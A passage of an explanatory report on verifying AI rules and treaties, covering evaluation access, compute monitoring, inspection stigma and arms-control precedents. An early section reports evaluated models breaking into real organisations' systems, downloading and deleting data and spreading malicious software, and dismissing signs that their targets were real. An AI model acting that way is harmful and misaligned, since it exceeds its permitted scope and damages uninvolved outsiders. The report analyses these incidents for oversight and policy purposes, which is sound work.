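Leaked know-how loses some of its value as rivals make the same discoveries, and an old model is worth less once better ones appear.

### When the test harms someone else

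Testing can also harm organisations that were not under suspicion. To measure a model's capabilities, evaluators often switch off safeguards that restrain it in ordinary use, so a mistake in the test environment can have serious results. This happened in 2026 in tests run by Irregular, a security firm that examines models for leading developers before release. Irregular was the testing partner in the Anthropic incidents that the European Commission later asked about.

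Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left the environment connected. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), three models entered the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, a model reached a company's database containing several hundred rows of live data. According to a later Anthropic assessment, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another case, harmful software from a model ran on 15 outside systems, including one at a security company. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had gone undetected since January.

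Other developers had used the same tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real website. Meta learned of its case from Irregular, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. A fictional company in one test had the same name as a real one, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that models from several customers were involved in that incident. The same victim therefore probably appears in more than one developer's account, so the cases can't simply be added up.

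The companies drew different conclusions. Irregular blamed a human oversight for the clash of names and said the incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model. OpenAI attributed its case to the misconfiguration and promised to review how it arranges outside tests. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google said its model had stopped each time and that the company did not need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked. Meta said its case involved neither an escape from a secure environment nor an advanced attack.

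In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. After further study, it concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and had tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. The revised account is more credible because it is based on more work and reflects badly on Anthropic's own products.

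Irregular puts the rate of such incidents below 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but it typically runs thousands of simulations before a release. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 and each run were independent, the chance of at least one incident in 5,000 runs would be 1 − 0.9999<sup>5000</sup>, or about 39%.

A government evaluator can make similar mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute found 19 events in July in which models went beyond the scope of a test, and two of them involved an OpenAI model, according to OpenAI. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access to make the conditions more like those of a human attacker. Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests, Semafor reports. This protects outsiders, but Irregular argues that some threats are hard to simulate realistically without the internet. Testing offline may therefore give an authority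 a less accurate picture of whether a model can attack real networks.

### What the safeguards leave exposed

The simplest safeguard is to keep the model on the developer's own servers and have the inspector work through an interface, which can offer some grey-box and white-box tools without releasing the weights. Log-probabilities can still reveal parts of the architecture. The suspected developer also keeps control of the machine, so it could read the test questions or substitute a model less likely to reveal a breach.

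For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the audited company can neither watch nor influence. But a record of what each evaluator did is one of the main defences against theft. The European Commission can have a provider's logs switched off, which protects the test but weakens the provider's security. A third party could keep the logs sealed unless someone alleged a leak, though both sides would have to trust that third party.

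On-site work keeps the files in the building. The developer can provide a reading room and its own laptops, and escort visitors, much as managed access lets a state shield unrelated secrets from chemical weapons inspectors. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The company also encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators can learn things from such conversations that no document contains, and searching them when they leave won't detect what they have learned.

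Under this arrangement, METR can publish without approval, and Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. At the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of outside access, evaluators need the company's permission to publish. This rule protects secrets well but would be useless in an investigation, because a guilty company could suppress the finding.

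A secure computing environment uses special hardware that runs only code both sides have approved. The inspector receives the result of a test without seeing the weights, and the developer doesn't see the test. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-funded state. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried the approach on Nvidia H100 chips, but as of January 2026 only with small systems that were not in production. Even if the hardware is secure, the approved code's output leaves the environment, so someone has to check that it can't leak part of the model.

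Vetting reduces the risk that an evaluator will steal. An authority can add confidentiality agreements, divide the work so that no one sees everything, and bar evaluators from joining a competitor for some years. None of this stops an honest expert who assesses several developers from passing on know-how by accident, a risk that Charnock and colleagues raise. A strict ban on working for more than one company would help but would shrink an already small pool of experts.

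The systems of outside organisations with access to a model need protection too, because each one gives an intruder another place to try. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* describes a report of unauthorised access to the model through a vendor's environment. At that stage, Anthropic had found no sign that the problem extended to its own systems.

### Whether weaker access would answer the question

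The right depth of access depends on the suspicion. Many suspicions don't require an inspector to see the weights at all.

| Suspicion | Least access likely to settle it | What can stay closed |
|---|---|---|
| A public chatbot gives forbidden help | Black-box access to the public version | Weights, code and training data |
| Refusals hide a dangerous ability | Black-box access without safety training, then fine-tuning if needed | Weights and training data |
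| A hidden input makes the model misbehave | White-box access on the developer's servers | Training data, and any copy of the weights |
| The developer trained on forbidden material | Controlled queries of the datasets | Copies of the data |
| The company ignored a bad test result | Dated test reports without the dangerous details | The model itself |

More of one kind of access doesn't make up for a lack of another. Charnock and colleagues note that an inspector with the full training data may still miss a backdoor that white-box tools would find. An authority that starts by demanding documents because that seems less intrusive could collect many secrets and still be unable to answer its question.

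An authority that suspects a breach can start with the weakest kind of access that could settle the suspicion, and go deeper only if the result leaves a specific point open. But a guilty company might alter the model between rounds. A cryptographic hash of the weights, recorded at the start, would show whether the company later presented a different file, although the authority would still need evidence that the first file was the right one.

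The same test applies to the conditions of an evaluation. Anthropic's incidents occurred in exercises whose intended targets were all inside the simulation, so Anthropic would have learned the same thing from a closed environment. The internet connection put outsiders at risk without any benefit. The UK institute had a better reason to give the models internet access, but it could have told them more clearly what they were allowed to do with it.

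Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification. That is fair only when the auditor has asked for no more access than it needs. A company that won't hand over its weights to settle a question about its chatbot's answers may only be trying to protect the weights.

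## What continuous monitoring reveals beyond compliance

An authority that doesn't need to see a model's weights may still want to monitor the computers that train and run it. An inspection ends after a few days, but monitoring continues, and someone with a year of readings can work out things that no single reading shows. Monitoring still looks milder than an inspection because it relies mostly on instruments and doesn't require anyone to read the developer's code.

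### What the instruments record

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides the authority's task into checking that declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. For the declared chips, it may need to confirm whether they were training a model, running a finished one, or doing work unrelated to AI. To rule out undeclared uses, it also has to know where the rest of the chips are.

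In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, imagines an agreement between the United States and China. Each state would have to declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. Daley points out that the same cluster of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor who checks one of these uses may therefore learn about the others.

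| Record | What it helps to check | What else it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Whether the owner has declared all its chips | How much computing a state could mobilise in a crisis |
| Power use | Whether a site is busier than its owner says | When large jobs start, stop and fail |
| Network traffic | Whether many chips are working on one job | How the developer connects its chips, and where the bottlenecks are |
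| Workload records | Whether a training run stayed below a limit | The training method and the size of the next model |
| Model use | Whether someone is using a model for a forbidden purpose | Customers' identities and private requests |

### How harmless readings add up

Suppose a data centre gives a monitor a few figures that seem dull. It has 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and they ran at 40% of capacity for 60 days. Sixty days is 5,184,000 seconds, so the total is:

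10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 5,184,000 ≈ 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

If this was a single training run, it was about 20 times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and the monitor has found a breach. Under an agreement with a higher limit, the same figures would show that the developer had complied. A rival could also use them to estimate how much computation had gone into a model the developer had not yet announced.

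Daily power readings also reveal when activity at a site changes. If the load stays high for two months, drops for a week and rises again, a rival can guess when one experiment ended and the next began. Frequent short drops may mean the hardware is unreliable. A site that becomes busier during every naval exercise probably does some work for the armed forces.

Coarser readings reveal less, but they become more informative as they accumulate. A monitor might receive only a daily yes or no about whether a large job is running. A single answer reveals almost nothing about the developer's plans, but a year of answers shows how long each large job lasted and how much time passed between jobs.

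Daley adds that an observer can combine such readings with satellite images, job advertisements, scientific publications and chip shipments. The observer can also store the readings and analyse them later with better tools. Vaynman argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that a state used to have a good sense of what it needed to hide, but now can't easily predict what a rival will infer from a scrap of data using AI. If the state later switches off the meter, the rival still keeps what it has already inferred.

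### When no level of monitoring works

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) model this trade-off between transparency and security mathematically. One state may arm in secret, and a second state wants to prevent it. In each period the second state can offer to share whatever the two are disputing, or take a costly step such as going to war or building weapons of its own. The first state can let monitors in or keep them out.

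For an agreement to hold, monitoring has to make cheating visible enough to deter it. In slightly simplified notation, this requires:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

- λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds, at which point everyone can see the new weapons.
- τ is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- S is what the two states together save by having an agreement.
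- G is what the cheat gains if it succeeds, compared with being caught and punished.
- k is the cost of the attempt.
- δ, a number below 1, reduces the value of anything that comes a period later.

The left side is the most the cheat can expect to lose through exposure, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. For example, if δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, S = 2, G = 5 and k = 0.1, the right side is 0.8 and the left side is 0.36 + 1.44τ, so the monitor needs at least a 31% chance of detecting an attempt. Doubling the chance that secret arming succeeds (λ = 0.4) would alone raise the required chance of detection to about 91%. An AI training run can finish within weeks, so an agreement on AI might need very close monitoring.

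Monitoring must also leave the observed state safe. The more closely the monitoring state looks, the more it learns that would be useful in a war or an arms race. Beyond some level of access, it would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. The observed state can foresee this and will refuse to allow that much access.

The trade-off therefore sets both a minimum and a maximum level of monitoring. If deterring a cheat requires a 31% chance of detection, but the monitor would rather attack once its access gives it more than a 20% chance of detection, no level satisfies both conditions. The two states then keep arming or fight, even though both would have been better off with an agreement they could trust.

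Coe and Vaynman also describe when the problem disappears. A state that can see enough with its own satellites and spies doesn't need the other side's cooperation. And if monitoring revealed only compliance, some level of it would always support an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring costs nothing to run, because inspectors' budgets are usually tiny compared with the cost of arming. Even so, monitoring in their model can do enough harm to make an agreement impossible. They also assume no false alarms. They say that a modest rate would not change the overall results, but that agreements become harder to sustain as the rate rises, because a state that complies may be punished anyway. Power readings and similar evidence about data centres are easy to misread, so the conditions for an AI agreement are probably stricter than those in the model.

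### Inspections in Iraq after 1991

After the Gulf War, United Nations inspectors went to Iraq to confirm that it had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Meanwhile, the United States was secretly helping Saddam Hussein's domestic opponents try to overthrow him. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

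Some of the places the inspectors most needed to see also held the secrets that kept Saddam in power. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them, and an inspector could learn there how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Almost every inspection that Iraq obstructed involved a site of this kind. Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

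Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had posed no danger to the regime, Iraq would have accepted them in full and there would have been no war in 2003. The pattern of obstructed visits supports their explanation of Iraq's behaviour, but their claim about the war is harder to establish. Iraq had hidden most of its biological weapons programme for years after 1991, which gave American leaders other reasons to distrust it, and they wanted Saddam gone in any case.

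The case also complicates the advice by Brundage and colleagues to draw adverse conclusions from an unjustified refusal. A compliant party may be unable to justify its refusal without revealing the secret it wants to protect. A refusal is also weak evidence if compliant parties often refuse. If 10 of 100 suspects are violators, and 90% of violators and 60% of compliant parties refuse, then 9 violators and 54 compliant parties would refuse. A refusal would raise the probability of a breach only from 10% to 9 ÷ 63, or about 14%.

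### The superpower talks

American and Soviet negotiators faced the trade-off throughout the Cold War. A 1951 CIA report noted that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons, but would also disclose more about American ones. Most of the agreements the two governments reached covered weapons that each could observe from outside. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks later succeeded. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites.

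Satellites alone could not verify compliance with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles in the late 1980s, because the missiles were smaller than those in silos and their launchers could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes.

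In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for access to only one production facility. It also devised a sensor that would detect whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles made there. The Americans understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations but judged that the arrangement would reveal enough.

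The Soviet leadership also reconsidered what it needed to protect, and concluded that its military's objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting Soviet power. An AI developer or a defence ministry could similarly exaggerate its need for secrecy. Before an authority accepts that a reading is too sensitive to share, it should ask what a rival could do with it.

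Signs of weakness can be as sensitive as advanced technology. In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how far its stocks of war material had run down, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". That discovery might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it. A state short of AI chips would have the same reason to resist an inventory.

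The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off matters in practice. For the talks between the great powers, however, their evidence mostly shows what officials feared and doesn't measure how much harm inspections would have done.

### Why data centres are hard to watch

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Daley uses work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who ask how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. The observer has to look closely if the uses look alike, and a close look exposes many unrelated secrets if the technology is deeply integrated.

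Missile silos are easy to recognise and stand apart from ordinary industry, but in biotechnology the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the building around it may be full of commercial secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of verification. Daley cautions that ordinary politics, including disputes over export controls and commercial confidentiality, was also to blame for this.

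Spacecraft became harder to control by treaty as they improved. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, and American and Soviet negotiators repeatedly failed to agree on a ban on anti-satellite weapons.

Daley places large AI data centres between silos and biotechnology in how easily they can be monitored. They are big buildings that use a lot of power and depend on a small number of chip suppliers, so an observer can find them fairly easily. It is much harder to tell from outside whether the chips are training a commercial chatbot or a military system. A limit on the number of chips would therefore be relatively easy to monitor, but monitoring a ban on particular uses would require seeing what the chips are running.

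### How doubt leads to more demands

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington was asking for seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have provided reassurance, but also given each side a chance to spy. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, rather than technical calculations. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

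Daley argues that AI monitoring could fall into a feedback loop. A state that fears spying restricts what monitors can see, so they remain unsure whether it is complying. Politicians and officials whose consent the agreement needs cite this doubt and demand stronger proof. That requires more access, which makes the monitored state more afraid of spying. Better analytical tools may not help, because a tool that finds more violations also extracts more secrets.

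Coe and Vaynman's two limits show why the loop is dangerous. Fear of what a rival can infer lowers the maximum monitoring that a state will accept, while demands for stronger proof raise the minimum needed for an agreement. An agreement that was possible when talks began may therefore become impossible before they end.

Some of the doubt may be sincere and some tactical. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley describes a dispute over tests in large underground cavities, which weaken the seismic signal. The effect was real, but nobody knew how practical it would be to dig a suitable cavity and hide the other signs of a test. Opponents of a test ban assumed that cheating would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it was and what would happen to a cheat who was caught. Opponents of an AI agreement could similarly argue that someone might split a forbidden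 training run among many small sites.

The 1963 talks are limited evidence for the loop. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, and the gap between three and seven inspections doesn't show that one side's secrecy had increased the other's demands. The INF talks moved in the opposite direction, as Washington reduced its demand from access everywhere to access at one factory, and agreement became easier. Daley's loop therefore depends on the monitor responding to doubt by asking for more access, but a monitor can sometimes ask for different, narrower evidence instead.

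A single suspicion could lead to the same sequence. Suppose an authority installs a power meter at a data centre and sees an unexplained peak. The company won't explain it because the job was for a confidential customer, so the authority demands the workload records. An authority can reduce this risk by deciding, before it installs the meter, which readings would clear the company and which would justify a further step.

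### When misuse monitoring exposes other people's data

AI developers already monitor how customers use their models, and this can reveal secrets of people the developer never suspected. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company says it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In it, Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of illicit distillation, which means covertly extracting a model's abilities to train a rival. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic says it found campaigns by seven China-based laboratories.

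Anthropic alleges that Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi chatbot, used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to send nearly 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic's Claude models and passed off the answers as Kimi's (NDTV Profit, *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*). Anthropic also accuses DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, of relaying more than 12.1 million exchanges over 14 days in July (NDTV Profit, *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches*).

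If the allegations are true, Kimi and DeepSeek users were unknowingly sending their data to an American company. One Kimi user, whom Anthropic considers likely affiliated with China's armed forces, asked whether a person tracked by hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. Traffic through DeepSeek contained working credentials for a Russian government database and material from a Chinese police case system, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. Other requests included names, email addresses and details of a Chinese technology company's AI programme.

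Moonshot declined to comment on the allegations. DeepSeek and Xiaomi, a third company that Anthropic accused of similar conduct, did not respond to a request for comment sent outside normal business hours. Before Anthropic made these allegations, China's Commerce Ministry had responded to US security agencies by saying that there was "no factual or legal basis" for accusations of industrial-scale distillation, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов, через которые китайская Moonshot AI тайно использовала*. China's internet regulator has since begun investigating Moonshot and DeepSeek, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*.

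The allegations come from a competitor with a commercial interest in them, and the public can't examine the underlying traffic. Anthropic also said it could not determine whether Moonshot had told its customers that their requests went to a third party.

According to Anthropic, the rerouting brought the data to its servers, so its monitoring did not cause the original leak. But the data can do more harm once investigators read, interpret and publicly describe it than if it sits in storage unread. Anthropic says it shared intelligence from its investigations with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. It has not said that this included the camera footage or the database credentials, but people whose data appears in such an investigation cannot control who receives it.

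A monitor can often detect distillation without reading many requests. Thousands of accounts that open at similar times and send requests in the same format are suspicious whatever the requests contain. Investigators may need to read a sample to show that the requests came from another company's customers, but software could first remove names, passwords and images. An authority that requires developers to monitor for misuse should also specify how they must handle any private information they find.

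### Technical ways to reveal less

Engineers have proposed several ways to let a monitor check compliance without seeing everything else. With hardware attestation, a chip or the system around it produces a signed record of its work, and a monitor can detect whether someone has altered the record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests computer clusters whose security both sides can confirm. Detailed records could enter such a cluster, but only a small amount of information, such as a finding of compliance, could leave it.

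Attestation would protect a developer's training method much better than sending workload records to a foreign agency. But the hardware would have to resist tampering by a state, and Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that existing chips may not. Attestation also covers only the chips that take part, so the authority still has to look for undeclared chips through purchase records or inspections that have their own hidden costs.

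Zero-knowledge proofs go further, because they let someone prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, have different colours. He holds them behind his back, decides whether to swap them and shows them again, and she tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess and would be right half the time. Her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be 1 ÷ 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers the friend is almost certain that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

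*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes that a state answer periodic challenges about its warheads with zero-knowledge proofs, which would show compliance without intrusive physical inspections. An AI developer might similarly prove that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing its data or method. In both cases the proof concerns a record, and someone still has to establish that the record matches a real warhead or training run.

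Such proofs can also be hard to produce for complicated questions. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers how to check an AI system's output, such as a conclusion about a drug, while keeping the data behind it secret. Ideally, the check would take much less work than the original computation and reveal nothing else. The paper cites earlier results showing that quick checks have limits for computations that rely on an "oracle", a component that the checker can only query, even without a privacy requirement. Those results don't concern treaties, but they give reason to doubt that a quick and private proof exists for every question an authority might ask.

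If a developer has to submit one proof for each large training run, the monitor learns how many runs there were and when, even if each proof reveals nothing beyond compliance. Submitting proofs on a fixed schedule, whether or not a run has taken place, would hide the timing.

Daley proposes a broader standard, which he calls filterability. A monitoring system should keep the compliance result technically and institutionally separate from everything else it collects, and the inspected party should be able to verify what the system collected, kept and disclosed. The INF sensor comes close to meeting the technical part of this standard. A promise by inspectors to ignore unrelated secrets doesn't meet it, because nobody can check whether they kept the promise.

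Vaynman had earlier called a similar requirement demonstrable control. The host of an inspection can decide where an inspector goes, but it can't control where she looks or find out what she remembers. With a fixed camera, the host can agree on the direction and resolution. AI analysis does badly by this standard, because to prove how little its software could infer, a state would have to reveal how the software works.

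Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that demonstrates a way to measure and reduce leakage in six bounded verification tasks. He adds that this work does not establish filterability for a whole agreement with a state as the adversary. A state could combine the results of many tasks over several years with whatever its own spies and satellites had found. Daley therefore wants designers to test how much leaks when someone repeats a query or combines the answers with other data. He regards it as conjecture that monitoring of AI computing can be filterable against a state.

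The simplest way to reveal less is to report less often, but this delays detection. If a data centre reported only its total computation each quarter, a 60-day training run that began on the first day would finish a month before the report. By then the owner could have copied the model. Daley observes that a system this slow provides information but not a warning.

A sealed meter could avoid much of the delay by keeping its readings on site and sending an alarm only when a training run passes the limit. The chips in the data centre described earlier performed 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, so they would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in just under three days. A compliant site would send only a regular signal that the meter was working, so a rival would learn very little about the dates or sizes of the site's smaller jobs.

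Such a meter would have to distinguish training from other uses, because serving millions of customers also takes a great deal of computation. An owner could still evade it by splitting a training run among several sites, each below the limit. Meters that compared their totals could catch this, but the comparison would need the same protection as the readings.

This kind of meter is better suited to investigating a suspicion about one building than to monitoring a permanent agreement between rivals. The authority can install it for a fixed period and program it to erase its readings at the end if it has not sent an alarm. Once the readings are erased, the authority cannot re-examine them if new evidence appears.

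## How an investigation marks a party that may be innocent

Even a sealed meter that never sends an alarm can damage the reputation of the company that hosts it. If an authority installs such meters only at sites it suspects, anyone who hears about the meter also learns of the suspicion. Customers and business partners may then treat the company as a probable violator before the meter has recorded anything. The company can suffer this stigma even if none of its secrets leak.

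Some stigma comes from gossip or prejudice, but some comes from sound reasoning. If an authority checks only suspects, it must have had a reason for each check, so the check itself is evidence of guilt.

### What a check tells an outsider

Suppose 1,000 companies are subject to an AI rule and 2% of them are breaking it. The authority checks only the companies that an alarm flags, perhaps based on power readings and tips from employees. The alarm catches 80% of violators and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

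- Of the 20 violators, the alarm flags 16.
- Of the 980 compliant companies, it flags 98.
- The authority therefore checks 114 companies, and the chance that any one of them is guilty is 16 ÷ 114, or about 14%.

An outsider who knows these figures should raise their estimate of a company's guilt from 2% to 14% on hearing that the authority is checking it. About six in seven checked companies have complied, but each now looks seven times as likely to be guilty as the average company. An outsider who hears only that the alarm catches 80% of violators may wrongly assume that a flagged company is 80% likely to be guilty.

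The authority can weaken this inference by adding random checks. Suppose it also picks 20% of all companies at random and doesn't reveal which companies it picked and which the alarm flagged. Because the alarm has already flagged most of the violators, the number of violators checked rises only from 16 to 16.8 on average, while the number of compliant companies checked rises from 98 to about 274. The chance that a checked company is guilty falls to 16.8 ÷ 291.2, or about 6%.

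| Share of companies picked at random | Companies checked | Compliant companies checked | Chance that a checked company is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 114 | 98 | 14% |
| 10% | 203 | 186 | 8% |
| 20% | 291 | 274 | 6% |
| 50% | 557 | 539 | 3% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 980 | 2% |

If the authority checks everyone, being checked is no evidence of guilt, but every check can expose secrets. Randomly checking 20% of companies raises the share checked from about 11% to 29%, which subjects 176 more compliant companies to that risk and catches less than one extra violator. The benefit also shrinks as the random share grows. The first 10% lowers the chance that a checked company is guilty by about six percentage points and adds 88 compliant companies to those checked, whereas going from 50% to 100% lowers it by about one point and adds 441.

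Random checks spread suspicion more thinly over more companies, so their value depends on how people react to slight suspicion. If a large customer drops any supplier it thinks is more than 10% likely to be guilty, 98 compliant companies would lose that customer without random checks, and none would with a random-check rate of 20%. If the customer's limit were 5%, the same rate would increase the number of compliant companies dropped from 98 to 274. The authority would have to raise the rate to about 26% to prevent any from being dropped.

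### Why clearance may not remove the mark

An accusation can stay in the news for weeks while people wait for the result, but a report that inspectors found nothing may get only one day's coverage. If half of the people who heard about a check never hear the outcome, those people have no reason to lower their estimate from 14%.

People who do hear the outcome may still have doubts, because inspectors can miss breaches. Suppose an inspection finds 70% of real breaches and never reports one that didn't happen. Of the 16 violators the alarm flagged, inspectors would on average clear 4.8, along with all 98 compliant companies. The chance that a cleared company is guilty would then be 4.8 ÷ 102.8, or about 4.7%. That is more than twice the rate for all companies and about ten times the rate for companies the alarm never flagged, of which 4 in 886 are guilty.

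The inspection would have to find 87.5% of breaches for clearance to bring a company back to the original 2%, and about 97% to make the company look as good as one the authority never checked. A short visit with limited access helps prevent leaks of the company's secrets, but it also misses more breaches, so it does less to clear the company's name.

### The Yinhe affair

In the summer of 1993, American intelligence agencies concluded that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying two chemicals used to make poison gas to Iran. John Tkacik, who ran the State Department's analysis of China at the time, remembered the evidence as "solid gold" (Van Heijst 2018, *Spy vs Spy*). The CIA worried that China would get rid of the cargo if it learned of the intelligence, so American diplomats first asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry in general terms whether selling such a chemical abroad would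 break Chinese law. The ministry said it would. The Americans made their accusation only after the ship had left Chinese ports.

The dispute became public in early August. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*, American officials had been quietly trying to persuade China to call the ship home when China denounced them for bullying. Hua Di, a former Chinese missile engineer working at Stanford, later blamed Washington for the publicity in the Stanford University News Service's *U.S. caught in its own game playing on arms control, scholar says*. The newspaper's account is more reliable on this point because it dates from the time of the dispute. If it is right, an accuser can't ensure that a suspicion stays private, because the accused may see an advantage in making it public.

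The US and Chinese governments contradicted each other about the ship's cargo. The Independent's *US cargo threat* quotes Warren Christopher, the US Secretary of State, as saying, "We have reliable information that there are chemical weapons on board that ship." An intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that there were "tens of tons" of the chemicals. The Chinese Foreign Ministry replied that the ship was carrying stationery, metals and machine parts, which the crew had meant to unload in Dubai for shipment to Iran.

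Tkacik recalled that customs officers in Singapore found the suspect container on the ship's manifest but couldn't open it because the containers were packed too closely together. American warships and aircraft then followed the ship, and several Gulf states would not let it dock. By Hua's account, it spent 24 days at sea. China agreed to a search in the Saudi port of Dammam, where Chinese and Saudi officials inspected all 600 containers with American experts present. The Americans went straight to the container they suspected and found toys and ballpoint pens.

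The State Department acknowledged the search had found no sign of the chemicals. Its spokesman, Mike McCurry, called the inconvenience to China "unfortunate" but did not apologise. He said credible evidence of such shipments required the United States to act. China said the affair had done it serious political and economic harm. It demanded a public apology and $13 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*.

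In public, the search largely cleared China. The Los Angeles Times' *An 'Oops' Episode, but a Correct Policy* (1993), an editorial that supported the American policy, saw no reason to doubt the result, since American observers had been there. The accusation did some damage to the United States instead. Chinese officials argued that if American intelligence was wrong about the Yinhe, it could also be wrong about Chinese missile parts in Pakistan, over which Washington had just imposed sanctions. Tkacik said China kept citing the case whenever the United States raised a new suspicion.

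Some American officials were not convinced and said privately that the chemicals had been on the ship when it left China and that the crew must have unloaded or dumped them. As the South China Morning Post's *Yinhe incident shows US bad light* pointed out, they offered no evidence, and American forces had been watching the ship closely. In April 1997, more than three years after the search, Robert Einhorn of the State Department told the U.S. Senate that the initial information had been correct and that "the Chinese lucked out".

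Einhorn's claim was weaker than Christopher's, however. Christopher had said that the chemicals were on the ship, whereas Einhorn said that someone had intended to put them there, which no search of the cargo could disprove. An accuser that restates its suspicion this way can keep it whatever the inspectors find.

Einhorn may still have been right. Hua said the chemicals had been on the original loading list but Chinese customs had stopped them. In his account, Beijing learned of the planned export only when it intercepted an American agent's report. If so, American intelligence was right that the export had been planned but wrong that the chemicals were on the ship, and the Chinese authorities did what the rules required. Hua relied on unnamed sources in China, and Tkacik said American analysts never worked out whether China had tricked them or they had been unlucky.

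Officials weren't necessarily irrational to stay suspicious. An official might have been 90% sure of the crew's guilt before the search and thought that a guilty crew had a 50% chance of disposing of the cargo. After the search found nothing, that official should still have been 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or about 82%, sure. Being cleared helps a party least when the accuser already distrusted it, and the United States had other evidence of Chinese chemical exports to Iran.

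The case gives little support to the idea that clearance fails because nobody notices it, because China had a foreign ministry and a national press to publicise the result. An ordinary company would find it much harder to get the same attention.

### Challenge inspections on paper

The search of the Yinhe was improvised. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in April 1997, has a permanent procedure for such suspicions, run by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Under the convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, states should first try to settle their doubts by asking each other, and a state that receives a question has ten days to answer. An accuser can also put the question through the OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member states. The Council then has to inform every party to the treaty, whereas two governments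 can keep a direct question between themselves.

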